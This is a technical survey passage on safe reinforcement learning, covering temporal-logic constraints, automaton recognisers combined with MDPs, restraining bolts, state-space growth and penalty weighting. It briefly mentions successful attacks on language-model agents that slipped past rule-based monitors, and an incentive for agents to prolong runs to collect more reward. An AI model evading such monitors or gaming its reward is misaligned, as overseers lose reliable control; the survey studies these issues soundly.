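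Finkbeiner and colleagues measured larger gains on a harder problem, generating a correct controller from a specification. On a benchmark with three receivers, neither of the two tools they tested finished within an hour without splitting, but one finished in 28 seconds with it. Rules that mention the same output are kept together, because controllers built separately might set that output differently. A faster method that works on the formula decided how to split each benchmark in less than 26 milliseconds, though it can miss some possible splits. Splitting helped little when specifications were already small and simple.

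### Readable parts and unnoticed gaps

The strongest practical reason to split a specification is that people can understand the parts. A reviewer can check every transition of a three-state automaton, and a designer can change one limit without changing the others. Quint and colleagues also point out that explicit constraints can be verified regardless of the learning algorithm.

Splitting a specification also makes the system's risk easier to estimate. If a specification has ten constraints and each fails in at most 1% of runs, the whole specification fails in at most 10% of runs, regardless of how the failures are related. Corazza and colleagues use the same kind of bound for a team's chance of success.

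In *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) train policies for simple tasks, then reuse them in combination without further learning. Their motivating example is a truck that must avoid certain neighbourhoods only when it carries hazardous goods. The method offers limited safety because the proofs assume that every action has a predictable result, and one of its two versions enters undesirable areas, though as few as possible, when there is no other way to the goal.

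The main objection to splitting a specification is that the small rules allow any unsafe behaviour they don't cover, and reading them one by one does not reveal what is missing. A single large automaton can also have gaps, but splitting by component makes omitting unsafe interactions between components especially likely, because each rule covers only one component.

A robot arm with separate dithering rules for its shoulder and elbow can still dither without breaking either rule. The shoulder moves left and right while the elbow rests, then the elbow does the same while the shoulder rests. Each rest resets that joint's recogniser before it detects a violation, so the joints can keep alternating and the hand can swing back and forth indefinitely.

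Some evidence suggests that such gaps occur in practice. Even after Kekatos and colleagues corrected their keywords, about three in ten successful attacks on language-model agents triggered none of their five rules. Remaining translation errors, rather than missing rules, may explain some of these misses.

Komenda and colleagues' algorithm can find one type of gap automatically. When a specification does not split, it produces a run that passes every part but violates the whole. But the algorithm needs an automaton for the whole specification to compare the parts with, and a designer who began with a list of rules does not have one.

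Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, accept that the user's list of unsafe actions will be incomplete. A shield blocks the listed actions, and the agent is supposed to learn to avoid the others. In three test environments, the agent learned to behave safely with short, incomplete lists. The method assumes that every unsafe action ends the run with the lowest possible reward, so the environment must already detect the dangers that the user left out. The agent also learns about an unlisted danger by running into it, which does little harm in a simulator but on a real machine means having the accident that the specification should have prevented.

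Quint and colleagues suggest that an agent's exploration could supply new constraints, given a safety objective stated in advance, but they did not test the idea. It would work only if that objective covered the danger that the original constraints left out.

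## Combining the recognisers with the task in one decision process

After choosing a set of constraints, a designer usually joins their recognisers to the task by building an augmented MDP, as for the corridor robot, but with several recognisers. Its costs no longer depend on the past, so ordinary MDP methods work again.

### The construction

Suppose that there are m recognisers, and that recogniser i has the transition function δᵢ and the translation function Tᵢ. A state of the augmented MDP is a list

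(q₁, …, qₘ, s),

where s is the task's state and qᵢ is the current state of recogniser i. Every recogniser begins a run in its start state, and the agent has the same actions as before. If it takes action a, the probability of moving from (q₁, …, qₘ, s) to (q₁′, …, qₘ′, s′) is

- P(s′ | s, a) if qᵢ′ = δᵢ(qᵢ, Tᵢ(s, a, s′)) for every i,
- 0 otherwise.

A transition has the same probability as in the task if every recogniser follows its transition function, and probability zero otherwise. For each possible s′, exactly one combination of recogniser states meets this condition, so the recognisers add no randomness and the probabilities still add up to one.

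The task's reward is unchanged. Each recogniser adds a cost Gᵢ(qᵢ′) that depends only on its new state. Versions that use rewards instead of costs sum the rewards from all the recognisers.

### The corridor with two recognisers

Suppose the robot in the five-cell corridor must obey both the no-dithering rule and the rule against stepping on the carpet within two steps of standing on the wet cell. The eight-state dithering automaton reads the robot's moves, with "stay" as the token that is neither left nor right. A second recogniser, for the carpet rule, reads the robot's cell after each step and needs four states, including a permanent violation state.

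| Current state | Robot now on the wet cell | Robot now on the carpet | Robot now on any other cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | On wet | Clear | Clear |
| On wet | On wet | **Violation** | Just left |
| Just left | On wet | **Violation** | Clear |

The augmented MDP has 5 × 8 × 4 = 160 combinations, of which 5 × 7 × 3 = 105 contain no violation. Some of the 105 never occur because, for example, the second recogniser is in "on wet" only when the robot is on the wet cell.

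If a violation ends the run, the robot never has to act in the other 55 states. If the run continues and the violation states are permanent, these 55 states record that the robot has already broken a rule. A policy may need this information when there is a limit on the probability of ever breaking a rule. Resetting the recognisers erases it.

The quickest safe route now looks like this:

| Step | Action | Cell | Dithering recogniser | Wet-to-carpet recogniser |
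|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | start | Start | Clear |
| 1 | right | wet | R | On wet |
| 2 | right | plain | R | Just left |
| 3 | stay | plain | Start | Clear |
| 4 | right | carpet | R | Clear |
| 5 | right | goal | R | Clear |

The robot is on the same cell after steps 2 and 3, but in different augmented states. A memoryless policy can therefore choose "stay" in the first state and "right" in the second, so that the robot waits exactly once.

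The dithering recogniser can also change the choice. Suppose the robot goes right, right, left and right. It is back on the plain cell, with the recognisers in RLR and "just left". Moving right would break the carpet rule and moving left would complete a dithering pattern, so only staying is safe. After step 2 in the table, with the recognisers in R and "just left", moving left would also have been safe.

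If the floor is slippery, only the task's probabilities change. Suppose a move to the right from the plain cell succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. If the recognisers are in R and "just left", the move leads to the carpet and a violation with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, the robot stays on the plain cell and the recognisers end up in R and "clear". The other 158 combinations have probability zero.

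A neural network agent must receive the recogniser states as numbers. Quint and colleagues represent each state by a list with a one in that state's position and zeros elsewhere. The network then learns to compress this list to about log₂ of its length, so each of the eight dithering states becomes three numbers. The network receives these numbers alongside its other inputs for simulated robots, and after the layers that process the image in Atari games.

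### The equivalence theorem

The recognisers are deterministic, so a history of the original process determines the state of each one. Every history therefore corresponds to exactly one history of the augmented MDP, with the same actions, probability, rewards and costs. The equivalence theorem uses this correspondence to relate policies with memory in the original process to memoryless policies in the augmented MDP.

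A memoryless policy for the augmented MDP can be used in the original process as a policy with memory. After each history, the agent works out the recognisers' current states and acts as the memoryless policy would. The two policies have the same expected return and expected costs.

In the other direction, any policy with memory can run unchanged in the augmented MDP. Rewards and costs in this MDP depend only on the latest transition, so by the standard theory some memoryless policy achieves at least as high a return. If the costs have limits, that policy may have to randomise, as in the earlier theorem on constrained MDPs. An agent can therefore search only among memoryless policies on the augmented state without losing return or increasing expected cost.

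The corresponding policies have the same returns and costs, but they may behave differently. For example, a memoryless policy may be unable to make a robot strictly alternate between two routes on successive trips, but one that picks a route at random with suitable probabilities can still match the discounted return.

### From labelled histories to one factor per rule

The theorem goes back to *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), in which Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove considered rewards that depend on history. In one of their examples, a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it. They call a larger MDP an expansion of the original process if it meets three conditions:

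- Each original state has one designated copy for the start of a run.
- Each possible transition has exactly one counterpart from every copy of its first state, with the same probability.
- Runs that begin in designated copies earn the same rewards as in the original process.

They proved that an optimal policy for an expansion gives an optimal policy for the original process. The designated copies matter as starting states because the other copies record earlier events. If a run in the corridor began on the plain cell with the recogniser in "just left", the robot would have to wait because of a wet cell it had never visited.

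Bacchus and colleagues wrote their rewards in a temporal logic that describes the past, and their algorithm labels each state with the facts about history that matter there. It finds these labels by working backwards from the reward to determine what must have been true one step earlier. Suppose a reward is due whenever Q holds now and P held two steps ago. Four combinations of P and Q are possible at any time, two with Q false and two with Q true. If Q is false, nothing is due now, so the label only has to record whether P held one step ago. If Q is true, it must also record whether P held two steps ago. This gives 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12 labelled states, compared with 16 if every label recorded both facts.

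A year later, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, replaced the labels with extra true-or-false variables. The current state and the variables' previous values determine each variable's new value. This method may record more history than necessary, but it never has to list every state. The planning algorithm can ignore a variable when it doesn't matter. For example, if bad weather makes a delivery too risky to attempt, the plan does not depend on when the order arrived. The method also covers cases in which history affects what an action does, as well as its reward.

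The version with one automaton per rule comes from Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*. They compile each formula into its own automaton and add its state to the task's state as another factor. Their logic can express any regular pattern over finite histories. One example rule requires a robot to get a new permission for each entry into a restricted area.

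Adding a rule requires only a new factor and leaves the existing ones unchanged, although the number of combinations multiplies. Brafman and colleagues also proved that if each automaton is as small as possible, merging states cannot make the whole construction smaller, because each formula's accepting states must remain distinguishable to assign the right reward. The proof assumes that any sequence of tokens can occur, but a real task can rule some out, as the impossible combinations in the corridor show.

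In this version, the agent receives a formula's reward at every step where the history so far satisfies the formula. A rule such as "never enter without permission" would therefore give reward at every step until the agent broke it, and the agent could collect more by prolonging the run. Brafman and colleagues also describe a variant that gives the reward once, when the agent chooses a special "stop" action. Penalising entry to the violation state avoids this incentive to prolong the run.

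In the 2017 construction, the automata read the state the agent is leaving, so they never read the last state of a run and can miss a violation there. Later versions read the state the agent is entering, so they never read the first state. With these later versions, if the corridor robot began on the wet cell, its recogniser would have to start in "on wet".

### Restraining bolts

The recognisers described so far read information that the agent also has. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) removes this restriction. Its restraining bolt, named after the device that limits what a droid can do in the Star Wars films, is a set of automata with its own sensors. The agent observes one set of features of the world, s, and the bolt observes another, ℓ. The bolt passes the agent only the states of its automata, along with a reward when the history satisfies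 a formula.

This lets different people design the agent and the rules. A robot with simple sensors can follow a rule about things it cannot perceive, and the same bolt can serve different robots. De Giacomo and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated settings.

| Setting | What the agent sees | What only the bolt sees | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Position of the paddle, position and direction of the ball | Which bricks remain | Clear the columns of bricks from left to right |
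| Sapientino, an educational game | Position and heading of a robot on a 5 × 7 grid | Colour of the current cell, and whether the robot has just beeped | Visit two, or all three, cells of each of seven colours, in a fixed order of colours |
| Cocktail party | Position of the robot, locations of people, drinks and snacks | Identity and age of each guest, and what each has received | Serve every guest one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors |

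In Breakout, an agent that could shoot at the bricks learned to clear the columns in order with five minutes of training, and one that could only bounce the ball learned to do so with an hour. In Sapientino, a robot that could move in any direction had three minutes to learn the two-cell rule and reached the full score of 14 visits. A robot that had to turn before moving had an hour to learn the three-cell rule and reached the full score of 21. The cocktail robot served both guests correctly after about a minute of simulation.

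These results show that agents can learn such rules, but give little evidence of how quickly or reliably they do so, because the researchers chose time limits long enough for a compliant policy to appear every time. The researchers also do not report how an agent would have performed without the automaton states. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee compliance during training, or even afterwards, since a bolt may require something the agent cannot do.

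A follow-up, *preemptive restraining bolts* (2023), also lets the rules use features that the agent lacks. It writes the rules in a logic about the past, as Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove did, which keeps each state's description short.

### A gap in the proof

According to Theorem 6, the main theoretical result about restraining bolts, the agent can learn an optimal policy for the original problem by learning an optimal memoryless policy for a smaller process, whose state (q₁, …, qₘ, s) omits the hidden features ℓ. The equivalence theorem alone does not establish this, because it assumes that the agent sees everything that affects the next transition.

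Writing q for all the automaton states together, the proof starts from the full process with states (q, s, ℓ). Its key step replaces

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) with P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a),

on the ground that q′ follows from q and ℓ′, so that ℓ is unnecessary. It is true that ℓ is unnecessary for calculating q′ once ℓ′ is known. But ℓ can still affect which ℓ′ and s′ come next. The correct expression is P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a) if the automata step correctly and 0 otherwise, and ℓ remains in it.

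In this counterexample, a robot starts in the workshop or the office, each with probability one half, and then goes to the hall. Leaving the workshop arms an alarm, but leaving the office does not. From the hall, the robot can leave by the front door, which gives a reward of 1 but sets off the alarm if it is armed, or by the side door, which gives a reward of 0.5 and never sets off the alarm. The rule is that the alarm must not ring, and the penalty for breaking it is 10. The bolt can observe whether the alarm is armed, but the robot can observe only its own location and whether the bolt's automaton has registered a ring.

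In the hall, the robot's input is "hall, no ring yet" whichever room it came from. If a memoryless policy takes the front door with probability p, its expected total is 0.5 − 4.5p, so it does best by always taking the side door, which earns 0.5. A robot that remembers its starting room can use the front door after the office and the side door after the workshop. It earns 0.75 on average and never sets off the alarm. All runs have the same length, so discounting does not change the ranking of the policies.

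So the theorem is false as stated. De Giacomo and colleagues define a solution as the best policy among those that may use the whole history of s and q, and in this example no memoryless policy does as well. The smaller process is also not well defined without further information. In it, the front door sets off the alarm with probability one half only because the robot is equally likely to start in either room. If the robot could choose its room, this probability would depend on its policy.

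Neither the published version nor De Giacomo and colleagues' preprint, which gives the same proof, adds an assumption that would exclude the example. Both versions assume that actions determine a joint probability distribution over the next s and ℓ, and that the agent's own features form an MDP when considered alone. The alarm example satisfies both assumptions because the alarm never affects where the robot goes. A year later, *Restraining Bolts for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020) again described the result as holding "under general circumstances".

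A sufficient condition would be that the probabilities of the next s and q depend only on the current s, q and action, not on the hidden features. Sapientino meets this condition because a cell's colour depends only on its position, and whether the robot has just beeped has no effect on what happens next. The cocktail party meets it if the same guests always sit in the same places, because the automaton records what each guest has received. If the guests changed seats between runs, the robot could not tell which of them was the minor.

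Breakout does not meet the condition, because the ball bounces off bricks that the agent cannot see, and the automaton's state does not determine exactly which bricks remain. The agents still learned the rule, so hidden influences do not always prevent learning, but they remove the guarantee that the best memoryless policy is as good as any policy that uses memory.

One way to close the gap is to pass the agent more information, such as a separate automaton state for "armed" in the alarm example. But De Giacomo and colleagues use the smallest automaton for each rule, and minimisation would merge "armed" with "not armed" because a ring violates the rule in either case. The designer would have to add the state and protect it from minimisation.

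Another option is the 1997 method of Bacchus and colleagues, which lets history affect what actions do. It could add a variable for "has been in the workshop", which the robot can calculate from its own features. Both repairs require someone to know how the hidden features affect the task, and part of the appeal of restraining bolts was that no one would have to write this down.

The agent can also learn its own memory instead of receiving an automaton's state. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) uses a neural network to summarise the history for the agent. A simple classifier could recover the automaton's state from this summary with more than 99.5% accuracy for two rules on a four-legged robot. For a grid-world rule that requires unlimited counting, average accuracy was 94% and varied widely between runs.

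These figures show that the summary contains the information, but not that the policy uses it correctly. The choice of network also mattered, as Mamba earned an average reward of 7.37 on the counting rule while two other types earned about 0.2. An explicit recogniser state is exact as long as the tokens are correct. A learned memory could supplement it by remembering things no rule mentions, such as which room the robot came from.

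### Reward machines and combined automata

Reward machines, the automata that output rewards, mainly describe what the agent should achieve. Their states represent stages of the task. For "collect the parcel, then come back", a reward machine has one state before the agent collects the parcel and another after, and returning earns a reward only in the second. The agent learns on pairs of a machine state and a task state, as in an augmented MDP. If the machine also covers safety, a violation usually incurs a penalty or ends the run, so the same reward measures both safety and success, whereas a recogniser with its own cost measures safety separately.

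Since the machine's transitions are known in advance, a learning algorithm can take each observed step, compute the reward and next machine state that would have followed from every other machine state, and learn from all the results. The same technique could work for safety recognisers. A single step of the corridor robot could provide an example for each of the 7 × 3 = 21 violation-free combinations of recogniser states.

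Manganaris and colleagues use a single automaton for both the task and the safety rules. To find the safety conditions, they look for automaton states from which success is no longer possible. In the state before each of these, they forbid whatever would trigger the transition into it. The augmented state contains the automaton's state and the agent's current subgoals. The agent learns one estimate of future reward and another of the lowest future level of safety. It then picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those it judges safe.

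This design suits rules that change as the task progresses, such as "avoid this area until you have reached the first goal". Separate recognisers can also handle such a rule if one of them reads both the area and the goal. The two designs differ mainly in maintenance and reporting. Adding a rule to a combined automaton requires retranslating the whole specification, and the method merges all the rules that apply at a given stage into one safety signal. Separate recognisers show which rule the agent broke and allow a different limit for each rule.

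Manganaris and colleagues compared their method, ACQL, with two others on three simulated robots: a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". The Logical Options Framework (LOF) learns a separate policy for each subgoal and heavily penalises every unsafe step. CRM-RS uses a reward machine and ends the run after a violation. The table gives the percentage of test runs that succeeded, in the order point mass, quadcopter, ant.

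| Task | ACQL | LOF | CRM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two goals in order | 84, 100, 99 | 99, 99, 91 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Reach two goals in any order | 99, 93, 99 | 100, 93, 76 | 61, 0, 3 |
| Reach a goal and always avoid an area | 100, 95, 85 | 0, 15, 9 | 4, 3, 4 |
| Avoid an area until the first goal, then reach the second | 60, 98, 88 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Loop between two goals and always avoid an area | 63, 83, 78 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

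LOF did about as well as ACQL on most tasks without safety rules, but it almost always failed on tasks that had them. ACQL did much better on those but was not fully safe or reliable, and its results on the point mass varied widely between training runs. The table does not give a violation rate, because a failed run may have been unsafe or may just not have finished the task. In a separate test with three goals and two obstacles, a simulated robot arm succeeded in all 16 runs, and the researchers then used the same policy on a real arm.

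Two further tests, which changed how the agent learns but kept the combined automaton, indicate where ACQL's advantage came from. The first removed the part of training that treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever the robot did reach, and the average success rate on all the tasks except the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. The second replaced the estimate of the lowest future safety with an ordinary discounted sum of costs, and success on the tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. Neither rival method used separate recognisers with separate costs, so the comparison with them does not show whether one automaton works better than several.

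## How large the combined state becomes

With two recognisers, the corridor robot's augmented MDP has 160 states, few enough to list. Each additional recogniser multiplies that number. Quint and colleagues put a dithering recogniser on each of the six joints of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Each recogniser has eight states, so together they have 8⁶ = 262,144 combinations, not counting the runner's positions and speeds.

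Describing which combination the robot is in takes far fewer numbers than there are combinations. A neural network can receive one list of eight numbers per joint, or 48 inputs, and Quint's embedding compresses these to 18. A seventh joint would multiply the number of combinations by eight, to about two million, but add only eight inputs, or three after embedding.

### Six recognisers or one product automaton

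A designer could also merge the six recognisers into a single product automaton that detects exactly the same violations.

| | Six separate recognisers | One product automaton |
|---|---|---|
| States to store | 48 | 262,144 |
| Entries in the transition tables | 144 | 191,102,976 |
| Inputs with a one in the current state's position | 48 | 262,144 |
| Numbers after embedding | 18 | 18 |
| Weights in the embedding | 144 | 4,718,592 |

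The transition table grows fastest because the product automaton reads six tokens at once. Each token can be left, right or neither, so the table has 3⁶ = 729 entries for every state.

Both designs produce 18 numbers, but the product automaton has a separate set of 18 weights for each combination, and training adjusts a set only when the robot is in that combination. With separate recognisers, the three weights for "front knee in LRL" apply in all 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations that include this state, so what the network learns in one combination can carry over to the others.

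### Which methods depend on the product

Methods that treat each combination separately need more memory and computation as the product grows. A table of action values needs a row for every pair of a task state and a combination. Even if the half-cheetah's positions and speeds were sorted into only 1,000 classes, the table would have 262 million rows. Learning from each step as if it had happened in every recogniser state also becomes impractical, because it would produce 7⁶ = 117,649 examples per step here, compared with 21 in the corridor.

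Exact model checking, which proves that no run of a system can break a rule, has the same difficulty. The standard method combines the system with the automaton for bad prefixes and searches the result for a reachable violation. *Intersecting Dense Automata* (Chistikov and Rino, 2026) speeds up this search for nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible next states for one token. Its construction moves the automata one at a time instead of together. For two automata with n states each, it needs on the order of n³ transitions, while the usual product can have n⁴. The number of states still multiplies, and deterministic recognisers gain little because they have only one transition per state and token.

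For other tasks, the work for each recogniser is added rather than multiplied. Running the recognisers takes six table look-ups per step, as does checking a recorded run for violations.

### Why a short input is not enough

The 48 inputs identify the combination exactly, so a network could in principle learn to respond correctly to every one, depending on which combinations occur in training. A million steps spread evenly over the 262,144 combinations would give fewer than four visits to each, with the robot in a different posture each time. In practice, the visits are very uneven. An agent penalised for dithering rarely has several joints one move from a violation at once, so the network has the least training data for the situations where a mistake is most likely.

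The network therefore has to generalise from the combinations it has seen to those it hasn't. This is easy if each joint can avoid its own violation regardless of the others, because then there are only 48 separate facts to learn. But the joints all move the same body, so the best action can depend on the combination. For example, if the front knee must not reverse, the back leg may have to keep the robot upright, and its options depend on the states of its own recognisers. A network that learned about each joint separately can then choose wrongly.

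### What makes the product smaller

If a violation ends the run, the designer can merge all combinations that contain a violation into a single state. The half-cheetah then has 7⁶ = 117,649 combinations without a violation, plus the merged state. The designer cannot merge them if the run continues and each joint has its own cost limit, because the costs depend on which joint broke its rule.

Many of the remaining combinations never occur. A joint's force is continuous and practically never exactly zero, so no dithering recogniser returns to its start state after the first step. That leaves six possible states per joint, or 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations, plus the starting combination and the violated state. The reduction is proportionally larger in the corridor. If the robot cannot move left from the start cell, it can reach only 23 of the 105 combinations without a violation. Adding one merged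 violation state gives 24 states in place of 160.

Minimisation merges states that give the same result for every future sequence of tokens. It cannot reduce the half-cheetah's 46,658 states any further. Any two combinations differ in at least one joint, and some sequence of moves makes that joint break its rule from one combination but not from the other. In the second case, the other joints can stay safe by repeating their last direction. Products of automata for constraints other than dithering can also be impossible to shrink. Chistikov and Rino note that for some pairs of n-state automata, no automaton with fewer than n² states can replace the product.

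Rules about the same component often overlap much more. Quint and colleagues' Breakout constraints include the dithering rule and a rule against four moves in a row in one direction. Each needs eight states, so the product has 64. But a paddle that has just alternated cannot also have just repeated a move, so only 11 combinations without a violation can occur. Merging all violations into one state brings the total to 12. A single recogniser that tracks the last three moves can enforce any number of rules that each forbid patterns of up to four consecutive moves. With three tokens, it needs at most 40 states, plus one for violations.

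### From a formula to an automaton

A single rule can also produce a huge automaton, even before the product is taken. *Composition of Nondeterministic and Stochastic Services for LTL_f Task Specifications* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Silo, 2023) states that translating a temporal-logic formula about finite histories into a nondeterministic automaton takes at most exponential time, and translating it into a deterministic one takes at most doubly exponential time.

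The two exponentials come from two stages. A state of the nondeterministic automaton corresponds to a set of subformulas that still have to hold, and n subformulas form 2ⁿ possible sets. The deterministic automaton must track every state the nondeterministic one could be in, so each of its states is a set of those sets, and it can have up to 2^(2ⁿ) states.

For the rule "whenever a holds, b must hold exactly ten steps later", the number of states grows exponentially with the delay. The automaton has to record in which of the last ten steps a held, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, plus one for violations. The Seaquest deadline automaton has only 31 states, although its deadline is three times as long, because surfacing meets every outstanding deadline at once, so only the oldest needs tracking.

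The number of automaton states can grow double-exponentially. Suppose a robot receives a list of cancelled door codes, one bit per step, and then enters a single code, which must not be on the list. A formula can express this rule in a length that grows roughly as the square of the number of bits in a code, but the automaton needs a separate state for each possible set of cancelled codes. With three bits there are 8 codes and 256 possible sets. With four bits there are 65,536 sets, and with five bits more than four billion.

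These are worst cases, and an agent may need only a small part of a large automaton. In one family of tasks that Abate and colleagues tested on a simulated robot, the automata averaged 1,162 states. Their method constructs a state only when a run reaches it. It built about seven states per run and completed 79% of the tasks. An earlier method that builds the entire automaton first had not chosen an action after ten minutes. Building on demand reduces computation during a run, but a proof that no run can violate the rule must also cover states that any one run does not reach.

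### Finding a history that satisfies every rule

Before training, a designer may want to know whether the agent can finish its task without breaking a rule. This means checking whether there is a sequence of tokens that every automaton accepts. The standard method, described by Wehar (2025) in *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness*, searches the product for a combination of states in which every automaton accepts. For k automata with a total description of length n, this takes time of about n to a power proportional to k, which is polynomial for any fixed k but rises steeply as k grows.

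Kozen proved in 1977 that deciding whether several automata all accept some common sequence is PSPACE-complete in general. The problem is therefore at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and no polynomial-time method for it is known. In the proof, the sequence of tokens is read as a log of a computation, and each automaton checks the entries for one memory cell. An automaton rejects the log if any of those entries is wrong, so a sequence that all of them accept exists exactly when the computation succeeds. In Wehar's version, a computation with n memory cells needs a number of automata proportional to n, each with only about log n states.

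The problem remains hard even when the rules are simple. *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (2010) proves that it is still PSPACE-hard when all but one of the automata have only accepting states and reject a sequence only when a transition is missing. A safety recogniser has this form once its violation state is deleted, and the other automaton can represent the task. *On the Complexity of Intersection Non-emptiness for Star-Free Language Classes* (2021) proves PSPACE-completeness even with two tokens and "locally testable" rules, which depend only on which short patterns occur. The dithering rule is locally testable. Limiting the length of a run helps somewhat. *Finite Automata Intersection Non-Emptiness* (2021) explains that the problem then becomes NP-complete if the limit is written with one mark per step. A proposed run is then quick to check, but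 finding one can still be hard.

Researchers had also derived more precise lower bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, and from its "strong" version. The strong version implied that for a fixed number k of n-state automata, no method could be substantially faster than nᵏ. In October 2026, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026) refuted the first hypothesis and therefore the strong version, so these bounds are no longer supported. The refutation does not supply a faster way to combine automata, because the old arguments only turned fast methods for automata into fast methods for 3-SAT. It also has no direct practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

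The PSPACE-completeness result does not depend on either hypothesis. Wehar's lower bound, which requires no unproved assumption, shows that no method can solve the general problem in much less than quadratic time, though this is far below exponential.

### Policies that take a set of automata as input

When the rules are fixed, a policy needs only the recognisers' current states, because training can teach it what each state means. If the rules may change after training, the policy also has to receive the automata themselves. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, do this without building the product. They turn the whole set into a single graph:

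- Every automaton state becomes a node, marked if it is the current, an accepting or a rejecting state.
- Every transition also becomes a node, labelled with the tokens that trigger it and placed between the two states it connects.
- The arrows point backwards, so that information about later states flows towards the current one.
- The current state of each automaton connects to a shared "AND" node.

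A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and updates it eight times by mixing in the lists of neighbouring nodes. The policy receives the AND node's final list, which has 32 numbers, as an embedding. After each step in the environment, every automaton moves to its current state, and minimisation removes the parts that no longer matter. The graph grows with the total size of the automata rather than with their product.

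The network learns the embedding before it is used in the real environment. In pretraining, the agent only chooses tokens, and every automaton in the set reads each one. The agent gets a reward of 1 when all the automata accept and −1 when any becomes stuck in a rejecting state. The automata are random variations on chains of small tasks, each of the form "reach this token and avoid that one". Each set used in pretraining contains at most five automata with at most ten states each, and small sets are the most common.

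In this artificial setting, the pretrained network succeeded on roughly 90 to 100% of tasks, including sets of ten automata, twice the largest number used in training. The researchers then froze the network and trained policies on a 7 × 7 grid of letters. These policies completed more than 95% of random tasks, while policies without pretraining barely learned. With a simulated robot under continuous control, the policies still handled ten automata if each task was short, but did worse on chains of five or more stages. Yalcinkaya and colleagues suspect that the robot often ran out of time. Training was also slower when large sets were common, so large combinations remained harder than small ones even with a compact input.

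These success rates are impressive for instructions the agent has never seen, but a failure rate of several percent is high for a safety rule. The experiments tested tasks that end and include things to avoid. A rule such as "never dither" has no final accepting state to reach, so it would need a different reward.

The 2024 method could also give two different tasks the same embedding, and then no policy could tell them apart. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training on pairs of automata. A second network searches for tokens that reveal a difference between the two, and the distance between their embeddings is trained to match the resulting difference in reward, with later differences discounted. If the network is large enough and training finds the optimum, two automata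 receive the same embedding exactly when they represent the same task.

The researchers trained this version on single automata with up to ten states and tested it on others with up to twenty. It gave a different embedding to every distinct automaton they sampled, and policies trained with it learned better than those trained with the 2024 embedding. However, the test counted two embeddings as different if they were more than 10⁻⁸ apart, and a policy might not be able to use such a small difference.

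The same work proves a limit on how many poor decisions a suitable learning algorithm makes before its policy is close to optimal. The limit is polynomial in the product of the number of environment states and the number of possible automata, where each stage of a partly completed task counts as a separate automaton. For a set of recognisers, those stages are the combinations of their states, so the limit still depends on the product of the recognisers' state counts, even though the size of the network's input does not. The grid experiments suggest that learning may be much faster than this worst case.

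## Turning violations into costs

An agent can use the recognisers' states to tell a safe move from an unsafe one, but only the costs that the recognisers produce give it a reason to prefer the safe one. A training algorithm can apply a fixed penalty for each violation, keep each constraint's cost below its own limit, or limit the total cost across all constraints.

### Fixed penalties

With a fixed penalty, the agent trains on r − λc instead of the reward r, where c is the cost of the step and λ is a weight that the designer chooses before training. This works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, but the right weight is hard to find.

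*Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives an example with two routes to a target. The safe route never enters an unsafe state and reaches the target half the time. The risky route reaches it more often but enters an unsafe state in 40% of runs. If the designer accepts a 10% risk of entering an unsafe state, the best policy takes the risky route in a quarter of runs, which makes the overall risk 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

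No fixed penalty makes this mixture the only optimal choice. Suppose reaching the target is worth 1 and the risky route succeeds 10 percentage points more often. With a penalty of λ per unsafe run, the risky route is worth 0.1 − 0.4λ more than the safe one. The agent should therefore always take the risky route if λ is below 0.25 and never if it is above. At 0.25, every mixture is equally good, including the one that takes the risky route every time.

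Trained agents can switch just as abruptly between ignoring a constraint and giving up on the task. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that reduces the weight of later rewards after a violation. Its tests use Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a limit of 25 on the average cost of a run. In a task where a car must press buttons, a penalty coefficient of 0.005 gave a return of 11.3 and a cost of 232, while a coefficient of 0.1 reduced both to zero.

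A larger penalty is not always safer. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) reports that the agent met a constraint on its final state 39.8% of the time with a penalty of 100, 79.7% with 350, and 49.2% with 1,000. The paper attributes the drop to very large penalties making the learning signal too noisy. These figures come from a single random seed, so the best penalty could differ in another run.

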